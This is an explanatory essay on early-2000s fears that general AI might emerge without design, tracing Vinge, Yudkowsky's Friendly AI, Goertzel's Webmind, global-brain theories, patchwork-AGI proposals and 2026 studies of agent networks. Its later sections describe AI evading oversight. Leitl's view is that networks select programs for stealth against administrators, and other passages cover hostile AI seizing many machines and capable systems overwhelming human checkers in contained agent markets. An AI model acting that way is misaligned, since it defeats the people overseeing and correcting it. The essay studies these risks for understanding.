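# The early-2000s worry that machine intelligence might emerge unplanned, and the plan to build a safe one first

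## Who worried about unplanned machine intelligence, and what they meant

Around 2000, a loose circle of programmers, futurists and academics, many of whom met on email lists, wanted to build a machine with general intelligence or to prepare for one. Such a machine is now usually called artificial general intelligence (AGI). The *Glossary of AI Risk Terminology and common AI terms*, from the research group AI Impacts, defines AGI as skill across at least the range of intellectual tasks that a human can manage. A "narrow" AI is skilled only at certain tasks, such as chess.

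Some people in this circle thought that AGI might emerge without anyone designing it. Computers were getting faster, the Internet was growing, and programmers had learned to evolve software through variation and selection. One of these processes might produce a mind by itself, or a research team might produce one by accident. A few people concluded that a team that understood its own work should build a safe machine first. Spontaneous emergence, the appearance of general intelligence in machines without a designer, covers at least three different events, and evidence for one is often not evidence for the others.

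### Vinge's essay

Much of the discussion drew on a single short text. Vernor Vinge, a mathematician at San Diego State University who also wrote science fiction, presented it in March 1993 at a symposium that NASA's Lewis Research Center co-sponsored. Vinge (1993), in *The Coming Technological Singularity*, argued that people would soon create something more intelligent than themselves, and that the old models of the future would then stop working. He called that point the Singularity. He saw four ways to reach it:

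1. Researchers develop computers that are "awake" and superhumanly intelligent.
2. Large computer networks, together with the people who use them, "wake up" as a superhuman entity.
3. The link between person and computer becomes so close that the user counts as superhumanly intelligent.
4. Biologists find ways to improve the natural human intellect.

Vinge did not think a conventional AI project was the most likely of these. He expected amplifying human intelligence with machines to be much easier than building a mind from nothing, and wrote that the growth of the Internet might bring on the Singularity first.

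The first three routes depend largely on better hardware, and Vinge relied on the trend of hardware improvement. The best-known statement of that trend is Moore's law, the observation by Intel co-founder Gordon Moore that the number of transistors on a chip doubles roughly every two years. Ten doublings over two decades increase the number about a thousandfold. Vinge concluded that he would be surprised if the event came before 2005 or after 2030.

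Those dates are less certain than the hardware trend, because they also depend on an estimate of how much computing a brain does. Vinge reported that participants disagreed about this at a 1992 workshop held by Thinking Machines Corporation, a supercomputer maker. A minority thought the largest machines of the day were within a factor of a thousand of the human brain, and most participants expected hardware to match the brain in ten to forty years. Another minority suspected that a single neuron computes far more than people generally assumed, in which case the hardware of the day might fall short by a factor of ten billion. If computing power doubles every two years, a thousandfold gap closes in about twenty years, and a gap of ten billion closes in about sixty-six, around 2058 if counted from the workshop. Vinge conceded that if the second minority was right, hardware progress might level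 off before closing the gap, and the Singularity might never happen.

Vinge drew his account of what follows the first superhuman machine from the British mathematician I. J. Good, who had described an "intelligence explosion" in 1965. Good argued that a machine able to outdo any person at every intellectual activity could also design better machines, since designing machines is an intellectual activity. Those machines could design better ones still, leaving human intelligence far behind. If the first redesign takes a year and each later one takes half as long as the one before, an infinite series of redesigns fits into two years. But this acceleration depends on a further premise, that each gain in ability outpaces the growing difficulty of the next improvement. If difficulty grows faster than ability, each redesign takes longer than the last.

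Vinge thought the event that triggered machine intelligence would likely be unexpected, "perhaps even to the researchers involved". He imagined them protesting that all the previous models had been catatonic and that they "were just tweaking some parameters". He had earlier argued that writing the software would probably involve many false starts and much experimenting, so self-aware machines would not arrive until hardware was substantially more powerful than a brain. Researchers working by trial and error on more than sufficient hardware would not know in advance which trial would work.

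Combined with Good's argument, this makes up the whole worry that nobody will see the start coming and little time will remain afterwards. Either part could be true without the other, since an unplanned machine might improve slowly or not at all, and a carefully planned one might still improve too quickly for its makers to control.

Vinge doubted that anyone could prevent the event. He argued that each advance in automation gave such a large competitive advantage that a law against it would only ensure that somebody else got there first. But because people would start the process, he thought they had some freedom to choose the initial conditions, although he admitted that the right choice might not be clear.

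### The people and organisations

The Extropians list was the older of the two main meeting places. Its core members were techno-optimist libertarians who were also transhumanists, who hoped to use technology to overcome the biological limits of human life. The retrospective post *a double feature on the extropians* lists the self-taught AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky, the philosopher Nick Bostrom, the economist Robin Hanson and the AI pioneer Marvin Minsky among the prominent members.

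The SL4 list opened on 6 February 2000, according to Timelines' *Timeline of Machine Intelligence Research Institute*. The name stands for "Shock Level Four", the top of a scale Yudkowsky devised to rank people by which future technologies they can face with "calm acceptance", as described in *Yudkowsky's scale of future shock levels* from the Foresight Institute, a nonprofit concerned mainly with nanotechnology. SL4 was meant for people who had got past the introductory arguments. Yudkowsky (2002), in *SL4 chat on Sat 5:30PM EST*, described it as a "topic focus" list and not a "free speech" one. The hosts of the SL4 chat room noted considerable overlap between their regulars and those of the Extropy Institute's room, so agreement between the two groups is weak evidence that they reached their views independently.

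Yudkowsky founded the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence (SIAI) in July 2000 with Brian Atkins, an internet entrepreneur, and Sabine Atkins. It was renamed the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) in 2013. The founders wrote on its tax forms that its purpose was to "Create a Friendly, self-improving Artificial Intelligence". "Friendly" and "self-improving" are both technical terms.

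"Self-improving" refers to what Yudkowsky called a seed AI, which he described in a May 2000 notice to the Foresight Institute as an AI that can understand and rewrite its own source code. The attraction is that programmers could start with something more modest than a human-level mind, as long as it was good at improving programs. It would improve itself, then improve the new version, and so on. MIRI's *Intelligence Explosion FAQ* lists this as one of several paths to AGI, alongside imitating the brain and approximating a formal model of perfect intelligence.

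If the loop ran very fast, it would produce a hard takeoff, a rise from roughly human to far superhuman ability too quick for people to respond to. Yudkowsky sketched one for the Extropians in August 1999, in *Re: Singularity?*. He wrote that, given a planetary computer network, some open-source seed AI code and a nanotechnology laboratory with poor security, it would all be over "before anyone has time to panic". He offered this more as a hope than a warning. Somebody had to write the seed code, so the sketch is about speed and carelessness rather than a mind arising from nothing.

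Yudkowsky used "Friendly", with a capital letter, to describe an AI whose goals are benevolent towards people and remain so as it changes itself. In *Creating Friendly AI 1.0*, Yudkowsky (2001) tried to set out the design features that would produce one. His concern with safety grew over these years, so his remarks from 1999 do not necessarily reflect his views in 2002. The charter of *LIST: Singularitarians*, an earlier list he launched in March 1999, gave the shared aim as bringing about the Singularity "as fast as possible". Timelines dates his realisation that a superintelligence would not necessarily follow human morality to between 2000 and 2003. His wish to build a superintelligence was therefore on record before much of his reasoning about the danger, and he did not give it up. He told a critic in September 2000, "We're here to build the superintelligence," in a message that Atkins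 quoted on the Extropians list.

Ben Goertzel ran a different project with far more staff. His company, Webmind Inc., incorporated in 1997 under another name, employed roughly 45 people on AI research and development, most of them in Brazil and New York. They were writing a program that would read the Internet, discuss what it had learned in English and eventually improve its own code. By April 2001 the company was filing for bankruptcy. The Singularity Institute had taken an interest in it. In October 2000, Atkins wrote that Yudkowsky was "working on" Goertzel and might get him to think more about Friendly AI. Yudkowsky replied to that message in *Re: 'friendly AI' research* (Yudkowsky, 2000).

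Hugo de Garis led the Brain Builder Group at ATR, a research laboratory in Kyoto. He expected to have an artificial brain of a billion neurons by 2001, according to the abstract of a 1997 talk, Krasnow Institute's *ATR's Billion Neuron Artificial Brain Project*. Goertzel's profile *Hugo de Garis* describes how he foresaw such work leading to a world war between advocates of intelligent machines and people determined to destroy them.

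The surviving evidence consists of list posts, essays, talk abstracts and the organisations' own documents. No survey shows how many people held the worry, and those who posted most were not a representative sample of those who read. The nearest thing to a structured exchange is *A Critical Discussion of Vinge's Singularity Concept*, which Hanson organised in 1998. He invited 34 people to comment on Vinge's idea, 13 did, Vinge replied, and a two-week open discussion followed on the Extropians list. The exchange is good evidence that Vinge's idea was widely known, but it doesn't show how many readers feared that machine intelligence would emerge unplanned.

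Fear also led to plans other than building a safe machine intelligence first. In October 2000, one subscriber posting under the heading *Re: Eliezer S. Yudkowsky' whopper* was badly frightened by the approaching Singularity, and would probably have lobbied to stop or delay it if they had seen a workable way. Seeing none, they planned to adopt self-enhancement early and hope for the best.

### Three kinds of spontaneous emergence

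The three events that people had in mind differ in what the humans are doing when the mind appears:

- A network becomes intelligent with nobody trying. People connect computers for ordinary purposes such as mail and trade, and the whole begins to think.
- Software evolves into a mind without a designer. Programs copy themselves, vary and compete, and selection does the work that an engineer would otherwise do.
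- Researchers succeed without understanding what they made. They want a thinking machine and have enough computing power to try a great many things, and one attempt works for reasons they cannot explain.

Vinge's second route is the standard example of an awakened network. He added that if computers were embedded in enough everyday objects, it might seem as if "our artifacts as a whole had suddenly wakened". His awakened network includes its users, however, so the superhuman entity would consist partly of millions of people. That is closer to what others called a global brain, a single mind formed by people and computers together, than to a machine that thinks by itself. Goertzel welcomed the prospect of a thinking Internet, while Yudkowsky, in 2002, rejected the idea that the Internet would wake up unaided.

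John Smart, a teacher who ran a website called Singularity Watch, clearly stated the idea that evolved software could become intelligent. Molloy (2000), in *Re: Simplify! A modest proposal*, copied the site's text to the Extropians list in September 2000. Smart wrote that evolutionary computation had been shown since the early 1980s to increase its own complexity "entirely independent of human aid", provided it had adequate hardware. He thought that by 2020 to 2030 silicon would have enough room for such processes to develop higher mental functions and eventually consciousness. This did not worry him, and he advised his readers to get out their surfboards. But a program's growing complexity under selection does not show that it is moving towards general intelligence, and Smart supported his prediction with hardware forecasts rather than an argument about the direction of evolution.

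James Hughes, another transhumanist writer, reportedly expected advanced AI to come from computer viruses evolving on the Internet. The source is a comment on the blog *Using Technology to Deepen Democracy* (2007). The commenter found this "tremendously less plausible" than building an AI intentionally, and counted the deliberate use of evolutionary algorithms as intentional building. That distinction seems right, because an experimenter who breeds programs at least chooses what to reward, while nobody selects viruses in the wild for intelligence.

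In Berkeley Lab's *Robot To Demonstrate Evolvable Neural Network Hardware*, de Garis described hardware that would grow small neural circuits at random, test each one, discard the poor performers, then copy the good ones with slight mutations and test again. Perhaps one mutant in a hundred would be an improvement, but hundreds of generations would take only about a second in all and leave a useful circuit. The circuits in his 1997 plan had about 100 neurons each, so a brain of a billion neurons would need some ten million of them. Evolving them at a second apiece would take less than four months, but no team could examine them all one by one.

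De Garis's group had set out to build a brain, and people would have chosen the tests and how the circuits fitted together. So although no engineer would have designed the wiring, the project is an example of researchers succeeding without understanding rather than software evolving into a mind. Vinge's scene of startled researchers tweaking parameters is the plainest such example, and the hardest to dismiss, since it requires only that competent people keep experimenting.

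### Webmind as a test of the boundaries

Webmind is hard to fit into these definitions for a different reason: its makers themselves used the word "emergence". In *Digital Intuition*, a manuscript from spring 2001, Goertzel, Wang and colleagues described a mind as a self-organising network of actors that recognise and create patterns in one another. Webmind had many modules, including ones for reasoning, language, numerical data and evolutionary learning, each with its own kinds of nodes and links. They held that the real intelligence lay in knowledge that would emerge as the different kinds of node and link interacted, rather than in any single module.

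This was still a deliberate attempt to build a mind, not spontaneous emergence from an awakened network or undesigned evolution. Dozens of people were working from a detailed theory of what a mind consists of, and evolutionary programming was one of several tools. A property can be emergent even when people design the parts to produce it.

It is harder to say whether Webmind was a case of building without understanding. Goertzel said the system was "transparent" in a way that a brain is not, because its makers could look inside and see how it did what it had learned to do, though he allowed that this was sometimes difficult. He also reported that version 0.5, finished at the start of 2001 with millions of nodes and billions of links, was very hard to tune because it had hundreds of parameters that interacted in complex ways. Had the program begun to think while his team was tweaking those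 parameters, the team would have been pleased and perhaps not very surprised, but it might have had trouble saying which settings were responsible. The stakes would then have risen quickly. The company had scheduled version 2.0, which was to analyse and optimise its own source code, for December 2003, and Goertzel thought this could in theory lead to exponential growth in its intelligence. A planned project could therefore carry much of the danger that people feared from machine intelligence emerging by accident.

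Goertzel's first attempt at the program, in 1994, was a network of simple actors that recognised patterns in each other, with very little built in. It showed no interesting behaviour, which he blamed partly on its small size. A larger version followed in 1997, and in late summer 1998 the team moved to specialised modules. Goertzel and colleagues still held that a self-organising network could work in principle, but had concluded that this was not enough to make a thinking machine. Their experience is a small piece of evidence about emergence, because connecting many simple parts had not produced a mind at the sizes they could run, even though they were trying to make one emerge.

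## Could a computer network become intelligent with nobody trying?

Vinge remarked that large networks might "wake up" but did not explain how. Several writers who expected a global brain did propose mechanisms. These differ a good deal, both in how they work and in how much designers would have to do.

### Proposed mechanisms

The British writer Peter Russell had the idea in the late 1970s, before the public Internet. An updated chapter of his book, *Towards a Global Brain*, describes human minds as the nerve cells and telecommunications as the nervous system. In an embryo's brain, cells first multiply and then connect. Russell thought humanity was passing from the first phase to the second, because population growth was slowing while the links between people were increasing.

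On his account, all this connection becomes a mind largely because of the number of units connected. Mayer-Kress and Barczys explain the reasoning in *The Global Brain as an Emergent Structure from the Worldwide Computing Network*. Evolution seems to have reached a new level of organisation several times when a system had about 10 billion units, coupled tightly but flexibly. Their examples are the atoms in a simple cell and the cells in the human cortex. The world had 5.7 billion people in 1994, so the threshold looked close. But a few matching round numbers are weak evidence for a law, and number plus close contact cannot be enough for thought, because a human liver has far more than 10 billion cells and does not think.

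In *The Global Brain*, Russell welcomed the prospect, provided the Internet was combined with a spiritual awakening. Otherwise, he warned, humanity would become "a planetary cancer". He later asked fellow enthusiasts whether the global brain would turn out sane or insane.

In *The World-Wide Web as a Super-Brain* (1996), Francis Heylighen and Johan Bollen of the Free University of Brussels proposed applying a learning rule from neuroscience to the Web. In the brain, connections between concepts strengthen when the concepts are used together. On their Web, a link would gain strength when readers followed it and fade when they didn't. If a reader went from page A to B and then to C, the software would propose new links from A to C and from B back to A, and keep the ones that enough readers used. They tried this on a small web of words with random links, which organised itself into a network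 of related meanings.

Software agents would then carry out the Web's equivalent of thinking. A query would activate some pages, the activation would spread along links in proportion to their strength, and pages that received it by several routes would score highest. For example, someone whose dog kept licking the mirror could describe this in a query and find documents about animals that like to touch glass.

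This is a much better mechanism than Russell's, but somebody has to write the learning rule and install it across the Web. Heylighen more or less accepted this in an interview with Goertzel, published by the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies (IEET). He said the global brain organises itself and is too complex for anyone to specify in full, but people can design some of its mechanisms, as they had with the Web and Wikipedia. He looked forward to the result, and expected its answers to become far better than any individual could give.

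Goertzel had the most elaborate theory. His essay *The Emergence of Global Web Intelligence*, from about 1996, started from a shortage of computing power. No single machine came near the power of a brain, and he saw little point in building a giant one. If a team spent three years wiring together 100,000 of the best chips of 1996, chip speeds would double twice in the meantime, and the finished machine would match only 25,000 of the best chips of 1999. The computers on the Web together already had enough power, and their owners kept upgrading them.

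He expected the programs on the Web to interact until the whole population "locks into an overall, self-organizing pattern", with a memory and thoughts that nobody had programmed into any part. He thought this required clever organisation as well as intelligent agents, because connecting the agents at random was no more likely to produce a mind than wiring pieces of cortex together "willy-nilly". His WebMind design, the origin of the company's program, was meant to supply that organisation. Web pages would become active agents that looked for patterns in one another and made and broke their own links. Each site running the software would build simplified models of the other sites and of how they represented it.

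Yet the same essay says that a Web mind might soon "emerge spontaneously, in spite of our collective lack of effort". Goertzel did not explain how the clever organisation would arise unaided. He came closest when he appealed to a general tendency of the universe to build ever more complex patterns, but that does not explain why the next pattern should be a mind.

Members of an email group that Heylighen had set up came closest to saying that a network could become intelligent without anyone trying to make it so. According to Goertzel, nearly all of them thought commercial software developers would make the Web intelligent through their ordinary work, without help from theorists. Only people who had published on the subject could join the group, so their agreement is not much evidence.

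Goertzel was "incredibly excited" about the global brain and wanted to speed it up. He treated its sanity as an engineering problem, though he worried that the most profitable Web mind might not be the sanest. Paulo Garrido, writing on a related list, argued that an organism has to limit the freedom of its components, which in this case are people. If society ever became an organism with a brain, he wrote, "most probably we should KILL such a being". Goertzel called this a natural fear, but thought the global brain would be irresistible whatever its faults.

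Goertzel's 2001 book *Creating Internet Intelligence* is mostly about how to build an intelligence on the Internet. In a review, Reschke described the book's plan for populations of agents that run on the Internet and together form one large computer, with one language for representing knowledge and another for actions. Reschke's main complaint was that Goertzel said too little about evolution, and so about what might happen when such agents combined.

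The technology writer Kevin Kelly tried to make the idea testable in his 2008 essay *Evidence of a Global SuperOrganism*. He called the sum of all connected devices the One Machine and made four claims about it, each stronger than the last: it is a manufactured superorganism, it is autonomous, it is smart, and it is conscious. His hunch was that it had passed the first two levels and was entering the third. He described two feedback loops behind this progress. Users taught the machine through their behaviour, as when Google used data from people who could spell to learn spelling, and its growing intelligence brought in money, which paid for more machines and attracted more clever people. Kelly welcomed this "intelligence without human troubles" and wanted people to notice it early enough to shape it.

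Kelly's evidence for autonomy came from traffic statistics. Telephone traffic used to follow a pattern with few extremes, but Internet traffic has a long tail, with many more very large bursts, which internal feedback can produce. He could only speculate about consciousness. Researchers in 2002 had examined some 300 million packets, the small units in which data travels, and could not trace about 5% of the malformed ones to hackers or bugs. Kelly wondered whether the network itself had created some of them.

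Unexplained packets may have ordinary causes, though, and long tails also appear in the sizes of cities and earthquakes. Google's spelling is better evidence of learning, but Google's engineers were working to make it learn. Kelly also predicted that the network would master more languages, answer more questions and become harder to turn off. These predictions have largely come true, but anyone who simply expected technology companies to improve their products would have predicted the same.

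### The exchange of February 2002

In February 2002 a mailing-list subscriber who posted as Zero Powers asked why anyone should care whether a networked operating system was conscious, if it performed as well as the giant thinking computers that others on the list expected. Another subscriber, Eugene Leitl, replied: "The network will not awaken, unless it is engineered to do so." On 14 February Yudkowsky agreed, and gave an argument that runs roughly as follows:

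1. Waking a network by accident takes enormously more computing power than waking it deliberately.
2. Delays between the machines, and the small size of each machine, raise the requirement further.
3. So long before the Internet is powerful enough to wake by accident, somebody will have built an AI deliberately on a local supercomputer.

The argument depends mostly on the first premise. A designer can aim for an arrangement that thinks, but without a designer, one would have to arise by chance from among a vast number that don't. The second premise is about splitting a mind across many computers. Parts that depend on each other's results must wait for messages to arrive, and the smaller each computer is, the more the work depends on the slow links between them.

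Yudkowsky expected people to build AI deliberately well before it emerged spontaneously from the Internet. He expected this even if OC3 lines, which were fast fibre-optic connections for the time, joined all the Internet's computers and nobody was using them for anything else.

Yudkowsky compared the Internet waking up to mice arising from straw and dirty shirts, a line he credited to the science fiction writer Pat Cadigan. It refers to the old doctrine of spontaneous generation, which held that mice came into being in heaps of grain and soiled linen. Given a planet-sized mass of straw and shirts and 850 million years, he wrote, mice will appear, "but genetically engineering mice would be a lot faster". He conceded that a network might wake up eventually, but claimed that people would build an intelligence deliberately first.

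That makes the argument hard to refute by pointing out that brains also arose without a designer, but it makes the argument depend on somebody trying to build an intelligence. If every deliberate project stopped, the third step would no longer follow, although the wait for an accident might still be very long. Yudkowsky gave no figures for either route, so "enormously" is a judgement. I think it was a good judgement in 2002. Nobody had described a process that would push ordinary network traffic towards thought, and companies deliberately trained today's systems with broad abilities in data centres. The Internet supplied much of the text those systems learned from.

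Leitl had a separate worry, which Yudkowsky shared. Computer security was in a "sorry state", and local networks were becoming very fast, with one-gigabit-per-second links in use and ten-gigabit links in design. A hostile program, or an AI built elsewhere, might therefore take over a great many machines, even if the network itself never became intelligent.

Less than a year later, a computer worm showed how fast such a takeover could be. *The emergence of AI* (Henson, 2004) cites press figures for Slammer, a program that copied itself between servers through a flaw in Microsoft software. In January 2003 it doubled every 8.5 seconds during the first minute and infected about 75,000 computers in roughly ten minutes. At the initial rate, one copy would have become 75,000 in a little over two minutes, but the worm's own traffic congested the network and slowed its spread. Code Red, a 2001 worm,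 had taken 37 minutes to double, which Henson thought might be slow enough for people to respond. Slammer was written only to spread, but an attacker could have added other instructions.

### A rough comparison with the brain

The network's connections can be compared with those in a brain using illustrative figures, none of which comes from the 2002 exchange. About 200 million nerve fibres join the two hemispheres of the human brain. If each carries 10 signals a second, and each signal counts as one bit, the traffic is 2 billion bits, or 2 gigabits, a second. About thirteen OC3 lines, at 155 megabits a second each, would match that. A single ten-gigabit connection of the kind Leitl mentioned would carry five times as much.

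Signals take less time to cross a brain than to travel between distant computers. A nerve signal moving at 10 metres a second covers 10 centimetres in 10 milliseconds. Light in glass fibre covers about 200,000 kilometres a second, so a message needs nearly 30 milliseconds to get from London to New York and 100 milliseconds to reach the other side of the world, even without delays from equipment along the way. That is roughly three to ten times as long as the signal in the brain takes. Russell had made a cheerful comparison of this sort, writing that his voice reached Fiji by telephone as quickly as his brain could tell his finger to touch the dial. But a signal to the finger travels well beyond the brain, where thinking happens, so his comparison only shows that the planet had shrunk to the size of a body.

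So raw capacity was not an absolute barrier in 2002, at least between well-connected sites, and longer delays might only have made a planetary mind slower. The comparison with the brain doesn't show much more than that. A nerve signal may carry more or less than one bit, and most of the brain's traffic stays inside each hemisphere. The figure of 2 gigabits is not a threshold for intelligence either, since people can still think and talk after surgeons disconnect their hemispheres. Most importantly, a line's capacity doesn't determine whether it carries thoughts or email. The comparison does give some support to Yudkowsky's preference for a local supercomputer, because the fastest links with the shortest delays were inside buildings.

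### Networks of AI agents

Yudkowsky's straw and shirts stood for ordinary computers running ordinary software. Many machines now run AI agents, programs built on large language models that can plan, use tools and send each other messages. People built each of these agents deliberately, but organisation among them might still arise by accident, and that could take far less luck than getting a mind out of spreadsheets and mail servers. His argument does not cover this case. He set aside linking up the Internet and then trying to create AI on it as "a different matter".

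Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues at Google DeepMind take this possibility seriously in *Distributional AGI Safety* (2025). Their "patchwork AGI" hypothesis is that general intelligence may first appear in a network of agents, none of which has it alone. In their example, an agent asked for a financial report delegates the search for news and company filings to a second agent, the extraction of figures to a third and the trend analysis to a fourth, then assembles the results. The group can produce the report although no member could do so alone. With enough agents and enough kinds of skill, such a network might cover everything people can routinely do.

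Several things could push the network in that direction without anyone aiming for AGI. Cheap specialists are often better value than one expensive general model, so firms have a reason to combine them. Shared communication standards let agents find and use each other's skills. The change could be gradual, or sudden if somebody introduces a better orchestrator, the program that splits up tasks and assigns them. Tomašev and colleagues also allow that agents might manage without an orchestrator by buying skills from one another. An earlier paper, *Virtual Agent Economies* (2025), notes that such markets may arise intentionally or spontaneously, and that by default agents would join the existing human economy.

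A patchwork AGI might have no clear moment of arrival, and people might not notice it. Tomašev and colleagues suggest watching for groups of agents that routinely solve problems in many fields that no single member could solve, and for stable clusters of agents that exchange unusually large amounts of information. They would run agent markets inside a controlled environment with monitored entrances and exits, require every agent to have a verified owner, and install circuit breakers that slow or halt trading when activity spikes. They acknowledge that the market is only useful if it can affect the outside world, that every channel to the outside is a possible leak, and that a capable system could send human checkers more decisions than they can examine.

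I find the mechanism plausible, but the hypothesis also requires the network to become intelligent before any single system does. Every improvement in individual models makes that less likely, even if it makes the eventual network more powerful.

The philosopher Susan Schneider reaches a similar worry from the older literature. Schneider (2024), in *From LLMs to the Global Brain*, sets out what she calls the Global Brain Argument:

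1. AI keeps getting smarter until there are "hyperintelligent" systems. These are either superintelligences, which beat people at everything, or "savants", which far exceed people in some ways and have serious deficits in others.
2. At least one such system is a global brain, with an integrated presence across the Internet and the ability to adapt as a whole.
3. People become nodes in it, giving and receiving feedback through phones, wearable devices or perhaps brain implants.
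4. If all this holds, the connected people are part of a global brain.

Schneider thinks the first and third premises are already true, since she counts current language models as savants. She is less sure of the second, because a global brain could have hidden capacities, but she expects it to become true within five to ten years if trends continue. Commercial incentives drive these trends, because companies such as Google's parent, Alphabet, gain by connecting their services and by using more general AI to do it.

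Much depends on how Schneider defines a global brain. It may pursue goals of its own, but it may also be "leashed in", meaning that an organisation controls it. A leashed-in brain could be little more than a very well integrated set of Google products, far from a mind that nobody planned. The emergence she describes is also "weak", meaning that the behaviour of the whole is unexpected given the principles that govern the parts, and many unintelligent systems also behave unexpectedly. More troubling is her scenario in which separate companies' services organise themselves into an opaque "megasystem". Each company might have made its own service safe without anyone checking the combination.

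### What large populations of agents did in 2026

Moltbook, a discussion site like Reddit whose participants are AI agents, opened in January 2026 and gave researchers a large population of agents to study. In *Superminds Test*, Li, Li and colleagues (2026) asked whether intelligence had emerged from the site's scale. They counted a group as collectively intelligent if its joint output beat the best that any member could do alone. Their own agents, disguised as ordinary participants, posted three kinds of task and left the others to respond.

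| Task | Posts | Posts with no reply from other agents | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Very hard exam questions | 2,158 | 98.4% | Threads reached the right answer to 0.14% of questions; two leading models working alone got 7.0% and 15.7% |
| School arithmetic, with the facts spread over several comments | 103 | 90.3% | 11 of the 12 attempts were correct |
| Continuing a count | 50 | 70% | 6 of 17 replies gave the right next number |

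The overall gap on the exam questions is mostly due to questions that drew no comments. On the 35 that drew any, the threads as a whole were right 8.6% of the time, against 14.3% and 20.0% for the two models alone. The threads still failed by the test's own standard, though the sample is small. The arithmetic is more revealing because agents that answered could usually combine what others had written, so they had the ability but seldom used it.

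The site also had fewer active agents than its size suggested. Li and colleagues describe it as having over two million agents. De Marzo, Marin and Garcia (2026), in *Collective Behavior of AI Agents*, collected more than 4 million posts and 19 million comments up to October 2026, and found that only about 185,000 agents had ever posted or commented. They also cite an investigation by the security firm Wiz, which found about 17,000 people behind 1.5 million registered accounts. The number of agents active each week peaked near 124,000 around the launch, then fell by more than a factor of ten. Reply chains hardly lengthened as discussions grew, and even in discussions with at least 25 comments, the longest chain was typically three.

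De Marzo and colleagues found patterns on Moltbook that nobody had designed. A few posts attracted most of the discussion, and interest in a post faded about as fast as it does among human users. Kelly had taken similar long-tailed statistics in Internet traffic as a hint of autonomy. But Moltbook's agents produced these patterns even though they mostly failed to continue a count, so such statistics are poor evidence that a network is becoming a mind.

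Moltbook is a fair test of whether a large number of agents is enough, and its results are direct evidence against Russell's kind of mechanism. Li, Li and Zhou (2026), in *Does Socialization Emerge in AI Agent Society?*, likewise concluded that neither scale nor dense interaction was sufficient to make the agents behave like a society. Moltbook is a much weaker test of the patchwork hypothesis, which relies on agents that delegate work and pay each other for it, because its agents had no such reason to finish anyone else's task.

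Other results from 2026 concern how the network is organised. *Social Networks of LLM Agents* (2026) reports that one setting, how widely each agent attended to the others, decided whether a group pooled its information or followed the herd. With narrow attention, a few dominant sources determined the group's accuracy. Wide attention restored the benefit of many independent views, provided that agents had balanced exposure to them. A pricing rule dealt with any source that still crowded out the rest. *Predictability of Collective Behavior in Networks of LLM Agents* (2026) also treats the network's shape as decisive when agents respond to what their neighbours do, because it determines what each agent sees.

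Goertzel's point about clever organisation has therefore held up better than his hope that it would arise by itself. But a company could supply that organisation without trying to build a mind, for example by writing a better orchestrator to cut its costs or a pricing rule to make its agents more accurate.

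## Could evolving software produce a mind nobody designed?

Natural selection produced the human brain, so intelligence can arise without a designer. Researchers have long applied the same process to software and circuits. Whether it could produce a mind in a computer depends on what it selects for and how much computing power it needs.

### How software evolves

Evolution in software has three steps. First, programs copy themselves, or somebody copies them. Second, some copies differ from the original, through copying errors or because the computer swaps parts between programs. Third, some of these differences affect how many copies a program leaves, so the variants that leave more become more common.

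Suppose one program among 100,000 leaves 10% more copies per generation than its rivals. If bad luck doesn't eliminate it early, its descendants will make up half the population after about 120 generations. So selection spreads an existing improvement quickly. It is much less help in finding an improvement that requires several changes at once, each useless without the others.

A program's fitness is its success in leaving copies. A researcher can determine that success directly, by writing a test, scoring every program on it and copying the best, or can build an artificial world where programs compete for memory and processor time without scoring them. On the open Internet nobody sets a test, and a program lasts if it spreads to new machines faster than people delete its copies.

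Goertzel expected AI systems on the Internet to have no built-in urge for aggression, because their fitness would depend on being useful to people. Eugene Leitl disagreed in October 2000, replying on the Extropians list that programs improving themselves on the network would face administrators who hunted them and took away their hardware. That environment, he wrote, "selects for stealth, cunning and optimal resource (CPU and bandwidth) use". Goertzel's argument fits a product that customers choose, whereas Leitl's fits a computer worm. But neither environment clearly favours general intelligence, and even a hostile one may not require it, since bacteria, which can't think, survive determined efforts to kill them.

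### Evolution on the open Internet

James Hughes, a sociologist who directed the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies, discussed programs loose on the network at the Singularity Summit, a conference SIAI held in San Francisco in September 2007. He said he considered AGI likely and probably very dangerous, according to the transcript, *Waiting for the Great Leap…Forward?* (Hughes 2007). He already regarded organisations as a kind of greater-than-human intelligence because they have memory and intentions, and he credited Russell's book on the global brain as an influence. He therefore doubted that people should look only for an intelligence designed in a box.

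An earlier speaker, Steve Jurvetson, had discussed evolving AI on purpose, but Hughes was worried about artificial life evolving on its own in the world's networks. He accepted that it might never become as clever as a person and might only match a cockroach, but pointed out that cockroaches, rats and feral dogs are extremely annoying. This is much more modest than the view the blog commenter attributed to him, that advanced AI would come from computer viruses. He also expected machine minds to be very alien. His family had kept a gecko for ten years, and he had never felt he was communicating with it, although he put their shared DNA at 60%.

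His example was the Storm worm, which had been in the news that week. This malicious program joined infected computers into a botnet, a network its operators controlled remotely. If a researcher repeatedly tried to download the program to study it, the botnet flooded the researcher's connection with traffic. Hughes quoted a security specialist who found this defensive behaviour new and a little scary.

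Hughes wanted governments and security firms to extend the existing systems for spotting computer viruses by developing detectors and countermeasures for self-willed machine intelligence, whether it had evolved or somebody had released it. He had looked for people in computer security discussing such threats and found very few. As a precedent for international control, he cited the Wassenaar Arrangement of 1996, under which some 40 countries restrict trade in arms and in technologies with military uses, including supercomputers. But he thought the monitors would probably need powerful AI themselves, and he wasn't sure people could control it any better than a soldier controls an elephant in battle.

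So he also proposed that people enhance their own intelligence to keep up, and that governments license dangerous capabilities and perhaps keep the most dangerous for themselves. He thought machine minds that could understand and obey the obligations of a democracy should have rights, and that industrial countries should share the gains from automation as jobs disappeared. He called the Friendly AI project a good one, but argued that a machine's motivations can drift or be edited. He also thought it was magical thinking to expect a few people in a computer laboratory to solve all the world's problems.

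Accounts of Storm's size differ greatly. Hughes said it had colonised up to two million machines. Bailey (2007), reporting on the talk for *Reason* magazine in *Will Super Smart Artificial Intelligences Keep Humans Around As Pets?*, put the figure at over 50 million. The only number of that size in Hughes's transcript is 56 million, for infected emails at a peak in August. Security researchers counted far fewer machines. An estimate by the company Damballa appears in Dark Reading's *What makes three of today's largest botnets tick, what they're after*. Holz, Steiner and colleagues (2008), in *Measurements and Mitigation of Peer-to-Peer-based Botnets*, and Kanich, Levchenko and colleagues, in *The Heisenbot Uncertainty Problem*, wrote programs that explored the botnet from inside.

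| Source | Machines | What the figure counts |
|---|---|---|
| Bailey | Over 50 million | Computers infected, September 2007 |
| Hughes | Up to 2 million | Computers infected, September 2007 |
| Dark Reading | 230,000 | Active in a 24-hour period |
| Holz and colleagues | At most 45,000 to 80,000 | Online at once on Storm's older network, October 2007 to February 2008 |
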